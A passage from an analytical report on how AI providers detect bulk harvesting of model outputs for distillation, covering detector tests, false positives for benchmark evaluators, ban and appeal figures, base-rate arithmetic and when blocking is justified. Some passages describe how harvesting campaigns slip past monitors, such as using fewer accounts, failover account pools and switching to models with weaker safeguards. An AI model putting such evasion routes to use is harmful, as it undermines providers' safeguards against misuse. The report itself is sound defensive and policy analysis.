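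The replies may help clear the team. If the model answers each question with a single letter, the whole month's replies contain about as much text as 130 worked answers to school mathematics questions, which would be of little use to a harvester. But evaluators often ask a model to reason before it answers. In that case, the team would have twenty worked solutions to each of 1,273 biology questions, which could make a useful training set.

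The repeated trials are also evidence of evaluation, but only weak evidence, because some harvesters collect several answers to a question and keep the best. A provider could check whether the questions come from a known test set. That would work for a public benchmark like this one, but many safety evaluators keep their questions private so that developers can't train on them.

### Khilar's evaluation sweeps

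Khilar measured how often legitimate sweeps cause alarms. He planted small groups of accounts in his chat logs and had them send the test questions from GSM8K, the set of school mathematics problems. In the development weeks, his two-scale detector (the version that kept the self-terms) flagged groups of 3 or 10 accounts 79% to 80% of the time. It caught simulated harvesting campaigns about as often. The results for the 17 unseen weeks were similar:

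| | Self-terms kept | Hollowed | Hollowed, several groups |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Harvesting campaign, 50 accounts | 86% | 100% | 97% |
| GSM8K sweep, 10 accounts | 87% | 100% | 97% |
| GSM8K sweep, 3 accounts | 88% | 34% | 93% |

The detector can't distinguish evaluation from training data collection because it responds to a shared shift of topic, which either can produce. When Khilar's groups ran MMLU instead of GSM8K, the detector flagged them only 2% to 7% of the time. Both are evaluations, but MMLU's exam questions are spread across 57 subjects, from law to physics, rather than concentrated on one.

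The hollowed version was much less likely to flag three accounts than ten, because it responds to many accounts acting together. A team could therefore lower its risk of being flagged by that version by using fewer accounts, but this would barely help with the other two.

The university team's fixed prompt and repeated trials would probably not prevent it from being flagged either, although near-duplicates lower the two-scale score in principle. In Khilar's simulated campaigns, exact repeats reduced detection only from 79% to 73%, a difference small enough to be noise. Campaigns with a fixed template in front of every question were caught 94% of the time.

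Khilar also tried filtering accounts by how predictably they moved from one topic to the next. One version kept 13% of the harvesting accounts as suspects, along with every account running an evaluation.

He had no more success with a simulated active test, in which the provider slowed down a flagged group in randomly chosen weeks and checked whether its work moved to other accounts. A legitimate team of 20 accounts with a shared queue triggered the test in 82% to 98% of runs. The university team's program would respond the same way, because it already moves questions between accounts.

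Khilar did not test a biology benchmark. School mathematics made up about 1.5% of the queries in his logs, and dangerous biology is presumably rarer, so the university team should stand out at least as clearly. But the unseen windows held only 64 to 252 accounts, so ten evaluators made up 4% to 16% of each. Among 100,000 accounts, the team would be as hard to find as a small harvesting campaign, unless the provider had already linked some of the team's accounts through metadata.

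The detector's measured false-positive rate of 1.8% doesn't include the planted sweeps. Suppose a sweep like Khilar's takes place in one week out of ten. The rate then becomes

0.1 × 87% + 0.9 × 1.8% ≈ 10%.

If the provider raised the threshold enough to stop flagging the sweeps, it would also miss many campaigns, because they score about as high as the sweeps.

### Document processing, synthetic data and red-teaming

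A law firm might want the rent, length and break clause from each of 40,000 leases. If it sends them overnight from one account with the same instruction each time, it will trigger the volume, topic and template signals. The agencies advise AI companies to monitor "enterprise-scale throughput patterns", which would include most large businesses that process documents this way. The replies contain facts from the firm's own leases, and a model trained on them would learn little beyond how to read a lease.

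Synthetic data is text that a model generates for use in training. Suppose a retailer asks for 20,000 invented customer complaints, each with a label, to train a program that sorts its mail. OpenAI's terms allow this if the retailer doesn't distribute the program, but the requests would trigger the same three signals. A classifier that detects requests for training data would correctly flag them too, so the provider would still have to check the contract before calling this harvesting.

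Red-teaming means trying to make a model misbehave to find its weaknesses. An automated red team may put many different harmful requests inside the same few wrappers, and may use several accounts because providers close some of them. OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign*, published in September 2026, describes operators who manipulated interactions with OpenAI's models to extract the models' protected reasoning. A red team testing whether this reasoning can leak has to attempt the same kind of extraction.

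The table compares four invented examples of these legitimate workloads with Alibaba's campaign. Its volume threshold is 500 requests per account per day.

| Work | Requests in a month | Volume | Topic | Template | Coordination | What could clear the customer |
|---|---:|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biology benchmark, 10 accounts | 25,510 | No (255 a day) | Yes | Yes | Yes | Known test questions, short replies |
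| Lease review, 1 account | 40,000 | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | The firm's own documents, replies limited to facts |
| Synthetic complaints, 1 account | 20,000 | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | A contract that permits the use |
| Red-teaming for two weeks, 5 accounts | 5,000 | No (71 a day) | Partly | Partly | Yes | An agreement with the provider, a record of reported flaws |
| Alibaba, over 3,500 accounts | about 50 million | Only near the peak | Partly | Yes | Yes | |

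On these measures, the university team looks more like a harvester than Alibaba does, because its subject is narrower and the other signals are similar. Only the total volume clearly separates them, and a provider can't calculate that until it knows which accounts belong together.

### Bans, appeals and reversals

Legitimate customers whom detectors mistake for harvesters may lose their accounts. The best public record of such mistakes is Anthropic's *System Trust and Reporting* (2026). Between January and June 2026, the company banned 11.4 million accounts, received 398,000 appeals and reversed 42,000 bans. It reported 1.45 million bans for the previous six months, and a blog post, *Anthropic bans can hit teams, APIs and billing separately*, quotes its appeal figures for that period.

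| | July to December 2025 | January to June 2026 |
|---|---:|---:|
| Banned accounts | 1.45 million | 11.4 million |
| Appeals | 52,000 | 398,000 |
| Reversals | 1,700 | 42,000 |
| Appeals as a share of bans | 3.6% | 3.5% |
| Reversals as a share of appeals | 3.3% | 10.6% |
| Reversals as a share of bans | 0.12% | 0.37% |

Bans rose nearly eightfold and reversals about 25-fold. Anthropic may have made more mistakes or reviewed appeals more generously, and the totals are consistent with either.

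Anthropic reversed 42,000 of its 2026 bans on appeal, or 0.37%, but the number of mistaken bans was presumably higher. More than 96% of bans were never appealed, and some innocent customers presumably gave up or moved to another provider. If the unappealed bans were wrong as often as Anthropic reversed the appealed ones, there were about 1.2 million mistakes in total. That is probably too high, since innocent customers have more reason to appeal, but the true number could lie anywhere in a wide range.

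Reviewers can also reject valid appeals, and a count of successful appeals would leave out those mistaken suspensions. In mid-2026 OpenAI announced that a fault had "caused some user accounts to be incorrectly suspended" and that it was restoring access. A customer wrote in *Account Deactivated*, a thread on the company's forum, that OpenAI was still denying appeals without explanation. In another thread, *Banned for no reason, terrible support*, an apparent support reply suggested that staff might have handled one customer's appeal before the general fix.

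The NSA, CISA and FBI advise companies to "subtly alter responses" when they suspect harvesting. If a provider did this to the university team, the team might publish a wrong score, and it couldn't appeal unless it learned that the provider had flagged it and altered the responses.

Counting reversals may overstate the number of errors, because a provider can restore a guilty customer who tells a convincing story. But these cases are unlikely to offset all the mistakes that are never appealed.

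Anthropic's totals are also of very little use for studying harvesting. According to its *Safeguards warnings and appeals*, Anthropic bans accounts for repeated violations of its usage policy, sign-ups from unsupported locations and breaches of its terms. A harvester in China could be banned for either of the last two reasons. The campaigns that Anthropic described in February used about 24,000 accounts, equal to 0.2% of the bans in the first half of 2026. If Anthropic had mistakenly banned 1,000 researchers as harvesters and later restored all their accounts, those would make up only 2.4% of its reversals.

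OpenAI publishes less about its bans. Its *Transparency & content moderation* (2026) explains how the company enforces its rules and handles appeals, but gives no totals. OpenAI also reports on its services in the European Union, as the Digital Services Act requires. The *2025 EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report Cover Letter* lists ChatGPT, its search function, custom GPTs, the developer forum and the video generator Sora, but not the API, where developers run most automated work. OpenAI also counts warnings as suspensions in this data, so even for ChatGPT the number of suspensions would not equal the number of people who lost access.

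No provider appears to regularly publish a false-positive rate for harvesting detection. The closest figure is less than 0.1%, which Khilar's timing study attributes to an Anthropic post from October. If that is the share of legitimate requests that trigger the classifier, up to about 25 of the university team's 25,510 requests would be flagged, and the outcome would depend on how many flagged requests lead to a ban. If the figure refers to accounts, each of the ten would have at most a one in a thousand chance of being flagged, assuming evaluators are no more likely to trigger the classifier than anyone else. Khilar's sweeps suggest this assumption could be badly wrong.

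### Suspensions of firms and researchers

A mistaken ban can disrupt a company's work, though the cause of the ban often remains unclear. On 17 April 2026 Anthropic suspended more than 60 accounts at Belo, an Argentine financial technology company. According to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic nuked a company's access to Claude* (2026), the notice mentioned a policy violation without naming the rule, and Belo could appeal only through an online form. Staff lost their conversation histories and the tools they had built around Claude. Anthropic restored access after 15 hours, by which time the case had attracted wide attention online.

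The ban on Belo was apparently a false positive, and OECD's *Anthropic's Claude AI Wrongly Suspends Fintech Firm's Accounts, Disrupting Operations* (2026), an entry in a database of AI incidents, also describes it as a mistake. Anthropic did not publicly explain what triggered the ban, so the case is evidence of a wrongful suspension but not of a mistake in harvesting detection. The same is true of the accounts that OpenAI restored after its fault. One customer in *Pro 20x Account Deactivated Due to Potential Guardrail False Positives* suspected a fault in OpenAI's abuse and fraud detection, but the only evidence they gave was that the dates coincided.

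In September 2026 Anthropic announced that it had cut off biology researchers who hid where they were and what they were working on. Tom's Guide's *Anthropic says it blocked researchers using Claude for possible bioweapon research* reports that the company did not know whether the researchers were trying to develop a dangerous pathogen. One had connected from an unsupported region through computers in the United States. The regional rules alone may have justified these bans, but they would also have stopped honest scientists who used the same workaround to reach a service unavailable in their country.

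Wired's *Anthropic Revokes OpenAI's Access to Claude* (2025) reports that Anthropic cut off OpenAI's access in late July 2025 and accused OpenAI staff of breaking its terms of service. OpenAI replied that testing other companies' models was standard in the industry, and Anthropic agreed to keep access open for benchmarking and safety evaluations. The two companies could settle this directly, which would be harder for ten students who receive an automated email.

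### Protected access for evaluators

Researchers asked for protection from suspension before the harvesting campaigns of 2026 became public. Marcus and Southen reported in *Generative AI Has a Visual Plagiarism Problem* (2024) that the image service Midjourney banned Southen, an artist, while he was testing whether it reproduced images from films.

In March 2024 Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues published *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming*, which asked AI companies for two commitments. Under a legal safe harbour, a company would not sue people who do safety research in good faith and follow its rules for disclosing flaws. Under a technical safe harbour, it would not suspend their accounts for that research.

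Anyone facing a ban could claim to be a researcher. Longpre and colleagues proposed that independent bodies, such as universities, vet researchers in advance, and that companies give reasons for suspensions and a fair route of appeal. They did not want companies to select researchers themselves, because a company might favour those unlikely to embarrass it. In a 2025 paper, *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough*, Longpre and colleagues renewed the call for legal protection and also proposed standard reports of flaws.

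Providers have since set up their own access programmes. OpenAI's *Trusted access for cyber* acknowledges that the company's automated monitors may affect legitimate security work while it adjusts them. Security teams that need more permissive models can apply to an invitation-only programme, but they must still follow OpenAI's usual terms. In April 2026, OpenAI's *Accelerating the cyber defense ecosystem that protects us all* announced the first participating organisations, including open-source security teams and large businesses. Anthropic's plan for trusted access in biology also relies on the company's own checks.

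These programmes give selected people access to sensitive capabilities, whereas the university team only needs the provider to recognise its 25,510 similar requests from ten accounts as a benchmark. The team could register the accounts, dates, test set and expected number of requests beforehand, and the provider could check the entry if a detector flagged the accounts.

A harvester could register too, but the agreed number of requests would limit what it could collect. The limit would have to be low to keep the harvester from benefiting at all, since Khilar's student model made nearly half of its total gain from the first thousand answers.

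Registration could also distort the evaluators' results, because a provider that knows which accounts are testing its model could give them better or safer answers than ordinary customers receive. An independent body could hold the register and confirm an entry only after the provider had flagged the accounts, so the provider would not know in advance who was testing its model.

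## Base rates and the reliability of a flag

Evaluators would have less need for a register if nearly every flag were correct. The share of correct flags depends on how common harvesting is, as well as on how well the detector works. If harvesting is rare enough, even a detector that does very well in tests will be wrong about most of the accounts it flags.

### Bayes' rule

Suppose a service has 100,000 accounts, of which 50 are harvesting. Khilar uses this share, 0.05%, to compare his experiments with a real service. A detector with a 90% detection rate and a 1% false-positive rate flags 45 of the 50 harvesting accounts. It also flags 1% of the 99,950 legitimate accounts, or about 1,000. Its precision is therefore 45 out of about 1,045, or 4.3%.

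The same calculation works for any detector. Let b be the base rate, d the detection rate and f the false-positive rate. Correct flags make up b × d of all accounts, and false flags make up (1 − b) × f. Precision is the correct flags divided by all flags:

P(harvesting | flag) = b × d / [b × d + (1 − b) × f]

This is Bayes' rule. The bar means "given", so the left side is the probability that an account is harvesting given that the detector flagged it. The detection rate is the reverse, the probability of a flag given that the account is harvesting. Anyone who concludes from a detector's 1% false-positive rate that a flagged account is 99% certain to be harvesting has ignored the base rate, a mistake called the base-rate fallacy.

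Providers don't publish their base rates, so the table gives the precision for three possible ones. The detection rate is 90% throughout.

| False-positive rate | 10 harvesting accounts (0.01%) | 50 (0.05%) | 1,000 (1%) |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 1% | 0.9% | 4.3% | 48% |
| 0.1% | 8.3% | 31% | 90% |
| 0.01% | 47% | 82% | 99% |

Published counts of harvesting accounts do little to narrow this range. The roughly 24,000 accounts that Anthropic reported in February would be 0.05% of a service with 48 million accounts, or 1% of one with 2.4 million. The count also leaves out any accounts that Anthropic missed.

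Even if the detector caught all 50 harvesting accounts, its precision would rise only from 4.3% to 4.8% if it still flagged 1% of legitimate ones. At the original detection rate, the provider would have to cut the false-positive rate to about 0.045%, or one legitimate account in 2,200, for half of the flags to be correct. If the number of legitimate customers doubled and the number of harvesters stayed the same, precision at the original detection and false-positive rates would fall to 2.2%.

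Accuracy, the share of all accounts that a detector classifies correctly, hides all this. The detector in the example is 99.0% accurate, but a detector that never flagged anyone would be 99.95% accurate. Erbacher (2022), in *Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity*, rejects accuracy as a measure of security tools because ignoring a harmless event raises it as much as catching an attack.

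Balanced accuracy, the average of the detection rate and the share of legitimate cases the detector doesn't flag, doesn't depend on the base rate either. Liu, Guo and Dong report a balanced accuracy of 95.1% for their detector and 87.4% for the best of its rivals. Both detectors caught every window that contained only harvesting, but their false-positive rates were 0.3% and 14.2%. If those rates held for single accounts, the detectors would flag about 300 and 14,200 innocent customers in the example.

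### Axelsson's argument

Computer security researchers studied this problem long before anyone collected language model outputs in bulk. Axelsson (1999), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, argued that the false-alarm rate is the limiting factor for software that monitors computers for break-ins. He gave the full argument a year later in a journal article, *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*.

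Axelsson's introductory example is a medical test that is right for 99% of sick people and 99% of healthy people. If one person in 10,000 has the disease, someone who tests positive has only about a 1% chance of having it.

He then imagined a small office network that writes a million log records a day. Two intrusions a day each leave traces in ten records, so 20 records in a million are evidence of an attack. Even if the software detects every intrusion, its false-alarm rate has to be as low as 1 in 100,000 for two-thirds of its alarms to be real. Lowering the detection rate to 70% reduces that share only to 58%. But if the false-alarm rate rises to 1 in 1,000, about 2% of alarms are real.

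Axelsson compared this requirement with published tests and found that several detectors had false-alarm rates ten to a thousand times too high. Detectors that looked for unusual behaviour did worse than the best of those that looked for known attack patterns. The detectors that Khilar and Liu's group built to detect harvesting also look for unusual behaviour.

Axelsson was also concerned about the people who respond to alarms. He found no experiments on security staff, but studies of operators in places such as power stations and paper mills suggested that most would stop trusting an alarm by the time half its warnings were false. In the 100,000-account example, a reviewer would see about 22 innocent customers for every harvester.

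The problem remained two decades later. Erbacher calculated that a network receiving 2.5 terabytes a day would produce about 443,000 false alarms an hour at a false-positive rate of 0.37%, which was typical of recent research. If each analyst could check 12 alarms an hour, the network would need about 37,000 analysts on every shift. In *Dos and Don'ts of Machine Learning in Computer Security*, Arp, Quiring and colleagues (2020) surveyed researchers whose papers they had reviewed, and 77% of respondents agreed that the base-rate fallacy is common in the field.

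Erbacher also found that researchers use "false alarm rate" for several quantities. Some mean the share of harmless cases that trigger an alarm, and others mean the share of alarms that are false. Khilar's timing study attributes a figure of less than 0.1% to Anthropic. If this is a false-positive rate, as Khilar describes it, and if it applies to accounts, precision in the example could be as low as 31%. If it is instead the share of flags that are wrong, precision is above 99.9%.

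### Accounts, weeks and requests

A detector can classify accounts, groups of accounts, single requests or a whole week of traffic, and harvesting is more common in some than in others. Suppose the 50 harvesting accounts belong to one campaign that runs for 12 weeks of the year, and each sends 600 requests a week, while a legitimate account sends 30. The provider can sort its customers into 500 groups of related accounts, one of which is the campaign. The table applies a 90% detection rate and a 1% false-positive rate to each unit.

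| Unit | Harvesting cases | All cases | Base rate | Precision |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| One account's week, over the year | 600 | 5.2 million | 0.01% | 1.0% |
| Accounts, while the campaign runs | 50 | 100,000 | 0.05% | 4.3% |
| Groups of accounts, while the campaign runs | 1 | 500 | 0.2% | 15% |
| Requests, while the campaign runs | 30,000 | 3.03 million | 1% | 47% |
| Weeks of the whole service | 12 | 52 | 23% | 96% |

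A weekly alarm for the whole service would be right 96% of the time, but it wouldn't identify any accounts. If the provider then used an account-level detector with the same error rates, 22 of every 23 accounts it flagged would be innocent. A claim that a detector is "96% reliable" therefore means little unless the provider says whether the figure refers to weekly alarms or flagged accounts.

The base rate depends on what counts as one event. Axelsson called this the unit of analysis problem and acknowledged that he had sidestepped it by treating every ten log records as one event. His imaginary network has two intrusions a day, so if he had counted days instead, the base rate would have been 100%.

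Counting accounts rather than exchanges can change whether harvesting seems to be growing. The Alibaba campaign reported in September had, at its peak, about a seventh as many accounts as the three campaigns Anthropic reported in February, but it sent more than nine times as many exchanges in total.

Some accounts are hard to classify as harvesting or legitimate, such as those in a proxy network that mixes harvesting with other customers' requests. If 5% of an account's requests are harvesting and the rest are ordinary, the provider has to decide whether to count it as a harvesting account before calculating a base rate. Counting every account in such a network could make harvesting look far more common than counting requests would.

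### Precision in Khilar's experiments

Khilar's two-scale detector had a precision of 94% to 100%, but a provider should not expect this on a real service. In his main tests, harvesting accounts made up 14% to 50% of each window, so an account picked at random had up to a 50% chance of being a harvester.

The detector in the 100,000-account example has a precision of 4.3% at a base rate of 0.05%. With the same 90% detection rate and 1% false-positive rate, its precision would be 94% in a window where 14% of accounts are harvesting and 99% in a window where half are.

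Khilar's lowest precision figures, 94% to 96%, come from tests with only ten planted accounts. But even in his largest window, which had 364 accounts, ten accounts are almost 3% of the total, over 50 times the share in the example. His precision figures also describe only alarms raised during a campaign. In a week without a campaign, every account the monitor selects is innocent.

Arp and colleagues warn that precision can be misleading when a test set contains a higher proportion of the rare cases than the real world does. Such test sets are common in security research, and Erbacher mentions one in which 40% of the cases were attacks.

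In Khilar's results, precision falls as the population grows. In populations of 5,000 to 7,552 accounts, where the 50 harvesters made up about 1% of accounts or less, the version that scored several groups had a precision of 73% in one setting and 54% in another. He estimates that on a service with 100,000 accounts, it would flag about 160 legitimate accounts a week. If it also flagged half of the 50 harvesting accounts, roughly as it did in his small windows, its precision would be about 14%. This is optimistic, because Khilar found no detector that worked reliably when harvesters were such a small share of accounts.

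### Combining several signals

A provider might reply that it never relies on a single signal. An account that triggers two or three should be much more suspicious, and Bayes' rule lets us calculate how much more.

The likelihood ratio of a signal is its detection rate divided by its false-positive rate. A signal that fires for 60% of harvesting accounts and 2% of legitimate ones has a likelihood ratio of 30. Before any signal fires, the odds that an account in the example is harvesting are 50 to 99,950, or 1 to 1,999. Each signal multiplies the odds by its likelihood ratio, provided that the signals are independent:

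odds after two signals = (1 / 1,999) × 30 × 30 ≈ 0.45

Odds of 0.45 to 1 correspond to a probability of 31%, up from 0.05%. A third independent signal of the same strength would raise the probability to 93%. Combining independent signals therefore seems to be a good answer to the base-rate problem.

Two signals are independent here if, among legitimate accounts, those that trigger one are no more likely than others to trigger the other, and the same is true among harvesting accounts. If the two signals always fire together, the second adds no information, so the odds rise by a factor of 30 instead of 900, and the probability that the account is harvesting is only 1.5%.

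Real signals fall between these extremes, and legitimate bulk work pushes them towards the worse one. Suppose one signal detects narrow topics and the other detects templates. A company that runs one task over thousands of documents triggers both for the same reason, and the university team that tested a biology benchmark also triggered a third. Suppose only 1% of legitimate customers do work like this and always trigger both signals, while the signals are independent among everyone else. Each signal still fires for 2% of legitimate accounts overall, so testing either signal alone would give the same results as before.

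| How the two signals are related | Harvesting accounts that trigger both | Legitimate accounts that trigger both | Precision |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Independent | 18 | 40 | 31% |
| Bulk work triggers both | 18 | 1,010 | 1.8% |
| Always fire together | 30 | 2,000 | 1.5% |

A small group of bulk customers is thus enough to remove almost all the benefit of the second signal. The combined likelihood ratio is about 36, compared with 30 for one signal alone. A provider that measured the two signals separately and multiplied the results would overestimate the strength of a flag as evidence by a factor of 17.

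The percentages are invented. To find the real ones, a provider needs to count how often legitimate accounts trigger both signals, instead of calculating this from each signal's separate rate. The accounts counted must be ones the provider has investigated and found to be legitimate, and they must include bulk customers.

More evidence does help if it is unrelated to bulk work. Suppose a further signal detects contradictory registration details, and is triggered by 60% of harvesters and 2% of legitimate customers, whether or not they work in bulk. Of the accounts that triggered both earlier signals, about 11 harvesting and 20 legitimate ones would also trigger this one, raising precision from 1.8% to 35%. But harvesters can make their registration details consistent, which would lower the 60%.

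A provider can also improve precision by searching where harvesting is more common. For example, after banning a pool of harvesting accounts, it could look at 200 new accounts that use the same network addresses. If 20 of these are harvesting, the detector from the first example would flag 18 of them and about two innocent customers, for a precision of 91%, compared with 4.3% on the whole service. But this search can't find a campaign that has no known link to an earlier one.

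### Testing every week

Providers run their detectors continuously, so a legitimate customer has many chances to trigger a false alarm. If the false-positive rate is 1% a week and the weeks are independent, the chance of at least one false flag in a year is

1 − 0.99⁵² ≈ 41%.

In the example, about 40,700 legitimate customers would be flagged at least once during the year. Even if the detector also flagged all 50 harvesters, only about 0.1% of the flagged accounts would belong to harvesters. If the weekly false-positive rate were 0.1%, a legitimate customer's chance of being flagged during the year would be 5%, and at 0.01% it would be 0.5%.

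The weeks are unlikely to be independent, because a customer whose work looks suspicious this week will probably do similar work next week. At the other extreme, the detector might flag the same 1% of customers every week. Only 1,000 legitimate customers would then receive flags, but each would receive 52. The real number of legitimate customers flagged lies between 1,000 and 40,700, and customers with specialised work probably receive most of the flags.

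This also limits what a provider can learn by waiting for a second flag. If a customer's flags were independent from week to week, a second flag the next week would raise the probability of harvesting in the example from 4.3% to 80%. But for a tutoring service that sends mathematics questions every week, the second flag is almost certain after the first and is no evidence of harvesting. *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* suggests waiting-time policies as a compromise between acting on every alarm and ignoring them all, but waiting separates harvesters from legitimate customers only if their later behaviour differs.

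False alarms accumulate for a whole service too. In Khilar's unseen weeks, about a quarter of the runs without harvesting produced an alarm within 16 weeks. A weekly false-positive rate of 1.8% would give about that result if the weeks were independent, and Khilar measured that rate for the version of his monitor that kept the self-terms.

Khilar also tested a method that limits the chance of ever raising a false alarm. The monitor starts with a score of 1. Each week it multiplies the score by a number that is large if the traffic looks unusual but averages no more than 1 when there is no harvesting. It raises an alarm once the score reaches 100. As long as legitimate traffic continues to resemble the calibration weeks, the chance of a false alarm is at most 1%, however long the monitor runs.

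This method takes longer to detect campaigns. With the amount of past data Khilar had, one week could multiply the score by at most about 9.4. Two such weeks bring the score to 88, so even the most obvious campaign takes three weeks to detect. By then, his student model had gained 12.7 percentage points, compared with 8.8 after one week. In most runs on the unseen weeks, the slower method did not detect campaigns with cover traffic within 16 weeks.

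### False-positive rates from small samples

All these calculations assume the false-positive rate is known. In practice, a provider or researcher has to estimate it, and an experiment with no false alarms doesn't prove the rate is zero.

Suppose the true rate is p and the detector runs on n independent legitimate cases. The chance of seeing no false alarms is (1 − p)ⁿ. A common convention is to treat p as too high to be believable if this chance is below 5%, so the highest believable rate satisfies

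(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05.

If a monitor raises no false alarms in n independent cases, the 95% upper limit on its false alarm rate is close to 3/n for large n. Khilar's hollowed monitor raised none in 24 weeks, so the limit is about 12% if each week counts as one case. Treating his 960 overlapping windows as independent cases would have put it at about 0.3%.

Khilar's 24 weeks are compatible with a false-alarm rate of either zero or 12%, and the difference affects how far an alarm can be trusted. For the service with a campaign in 12 of its 52 weeks, every alarm is correct if the monitor never raises a false one. If it raises a false alarm in 12% of the 40 weeks without harvesting, there are about five false alarms for every eleven correct ones, and precision is 69%.

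Showing that a weekly false-alarm rate is below 1% takes 299 independent weeks without a false alarm, or nearly six years, and showing that it is below 0.1% takes about 58 years. By then the service and its customers would have changed so much that the early weeks would be a poor guide to the present.

Researchers have barely tested detectors at the false-positive rates needed when the base rate is low. In one comparison, Khilar retrospectively set his threshold so that 0.1% of windows without harvesting would trigger an alarm, and his detector still caught 88% of the campaigns. He warns that the threshold depended on only about three false alarms, so the result is only a rough indication.

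Providers are better placed to measure the rate for single accounts, since they have so many. Finding no false flags among about 30,000 independent legitimate accounts would show that the rate is below 0.01%, and a large provider could examine that many in a day. It would have to investigate every flagged account to find out which flags were false, and allow for customers who act alike, because a class of 30 students with the same assignment provides little more information than one student.

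## Whether a flag justifies blocking

A low precision doesn't by itself settle whether a provider should block the accounts it flags. In the 100,000-account example, 4.3% of flags are correct, so blocking every flagged account would stop 45 harvesting accounts and cut off about 1,000 legitimate ones. Anyone who thinks this is worthwhile has to accept four premises:

1. A flag makes it likely enough that the account is harvesting.
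2. Harvesting does serious harm.
3. Blocking the account prevents that harm.
4. The provider can repair its mistakes.

How likely is "likely enough" depends on the amount of harm, the effect of a block and the cost of a mistake.

### The blocking rule

Let p be the probability that a flagged account is harvesting, B the harm of a successful harvest, r the chance that blocking prevents it, and C the cost of a wrongful block. On average, blocking prevents harm of p × r × B and costs legitimate customers (1 − p) × C. It does more good than harm when

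p × r × B > (1 − p) × C,

which rearranges to

p > C / (rB + C).

Only the ratio of B to C matters, so the provider doesn't need to assign a monetary value to either. The table shows the lowest probability that justifies a block.

| Harm of a harvest | Blocking always works (r = 1) | Works half the time (r = 0.5) | Works one time in ten (r = 0.1) |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 10 times a wrongful block | 9.1% | 17% | 50% |
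| 100 times | 1.0% | 2.0% | 9.1% |
| 1,000 times | 0.1% | 0.2% | 1.0% |

Suppose a harvest is 100 times as bad as a wrongful block, and 4.3% of flagged accounts are harvesting. Blocking every flagged account is justified if it always stops the harvest, but not if it works only one time in ten. To be justified, blocking must work more than about 22% of the time.

B is easy to overstate when a campaign uses many accounts. If 50 accounts together cause harm H, each contributes about H/50, so a provider that counted all of H against each account would overstate B by a factor of 50.

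The rule also allows outcomes that many customers would call unfair. If B is 1,000 times C and blocking is perfect, a provider could ban nearly a thousand innocent customers to stop one harvester. A provider might answer that a business doesn't have to meet a court's standards. That answer is less persuasive when an innocent customer's own business depends on the model.

### How much harm a harvest does

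Some harvests are plainly serious. According to Anthropic, Zhipu tried to give its own model stronger cyber capabilities by turning public records of software vulnerabilities into hacking challenges, having another American company's best model solve them, and using Claude mainly to grade the solutions. A far less serious case would be a small firm that trains a customer-service chatbot on a few thousand answers and costs the provider some sales. Either could trigger the same flag, although B might be thousands of times higher for Zhipu.

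It is also hard to measure how much a harvest contributed to a finished model. Just Security, an American law and policy site, argues that China's apparent efficiency gains "did not rest on engineering alone". The NSA, CISA and FBI call DeepSeek's published training cost of $5.6 million misleading because it leaves out the cost of harvested data. Both points may be right, but neither shows how much worse the models would have been without that data.

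A provider deciding whether to block should count only the harm still to come. In Khilar's experiment, a campaign of 10,000 queries raised the student model's score by 15.9 points, 8.8 of which came by the first weekly alarm. If harm is proportional to the score gain, a perfect block at that point prevents at most 45% of the harm. When B is 100 times C, counting only that share raises the threshold from 1.0% to 2.2%. Khilar's slower method, which limits false alarms over the monitor's whole lifetime, leaves 20% of the gain to prevent and raises the threshold to 4.7%. For his student model that could already do the mathematics, a block after the first hundred answers would have prevented nothing.

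The provider decides whether to block, but most of the harm from a wrongful block falls on the customer. Suppose the provider loses only a tenth as much as the customer and the public do together, and counts only its own loss. With r at 0.1 and a true B of 100 times C, its threshold for blocking falls from 9.1% to 1.0%, so it will block on a 4.3% flag that doesn't justify blocking. The provider may also undercount B, which would raise its threshold, because the danger from a copied model without safeguards falls largely on the public. Another pressure against blocking is that AI companies have to trade off preventing misuse against easy access to their products, as Toner (2026) pointed out in April testimony to the US Senate Judiciary Committee.

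### Where harvesters go after a ban

The best-documented ban had little apparent effect on the harvester. When Anthropic closed Alibaba's first pool of accounts, the traffic quickly moved to a second.

Anthropic doesn't say how long the interruption lasted. If Alibaba lost two days of a 92-day campaign, the ban prevented about 2% of the collection. With that fraction as r and B at 100 times C, the threshold for blocking would be about 32%.

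Some harvesters prepare for bans with automated failover, according to the NSA, CISA and FBI. MiniMax redirected its traffic to a new Claude model within 24 hours of release, according to SecureWorld's *U.S. Agencies Call Out China's Industrial-Scale Distillation of Frontier AI Models* (2026). MiniMax was responding to a new product rather than a ban, but its speed suggests that such a company can change the source of a harvest very quickly.

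Stronger safeguards can also lead a harvester to switch to a competitor's model. Zhipu first tried to harvest cyber capabilities from Anthropic's Fable model, which had stronger safeguards than older models. It gave up and switched to Claude Opus 4.6 and another company's leading model because, according to Anthropic, its staff judged their safeguards to be weaker. The value of r was high for Fable but much lower for the world as a whole, since Zhipu still ran the campaign.

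Providers could reduce this displacement by sharing what they find, as the three agencies recommend. But a customer wrongly flagged by one company might then lose access to several. SecureWorld notes that the agencies didn't specify who should organise the sharing or what legal protection the companies would have.

Displacement matters most when the evidence is weak. If a provider is 99% sure that an account belongs to a campaign, and B is 100 times C, a ban is worthwhile even with only a 1 in 5,000 chance of preventing the harm, because it is so unlikely to hurt an innocent customer. So Anthropic was probably right to ban the first Alibaba pool, even though Alibaba had another. But an equally low chance of preventing harm would be a strong reason not to ban the 1,045 accounts in the example.

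### Whether mistakes can be repaired

A wrongful ban costs much less if the customer gets the account back soon. Suppose an outage of a day costs one unit and a permanent loss costs 50. If 90% of innocent customers recover their accounts within a day, the average cost is

C = 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 50 = 5.9.

Most of that comes from the one customer in ten who never recovers the account. A provider could reduce C a great deal by finding the customers who don't appeal, but hardly at all by reinstating the others faster. Since people appealed fewer than 4% of Anthropic's bans, a provider that relies on appeals to correct its errors is probably underestimating C.

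A provider can limit the damage by blocking individual requests instead of whole accounts. Radar Digital's *Anthropic reduces extraction of Claude's reasoning by up to 100 times* (2026) reports that Anthropic can block a legitimate request and still charge for it. If the company's false-positive rate of under 0.1% applies to requests, the university team would lose at most about 25 answers. That is far better than losing ten accounts if the missing answers are scattered at random, but the team's score will be wrong if they are all answers to the most dangerous questions.

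### Responses short of a ban

Each response has its own r and C, so each has its own threshold. The table shows five responses applied to the university team and to a harvester with spare accounts.

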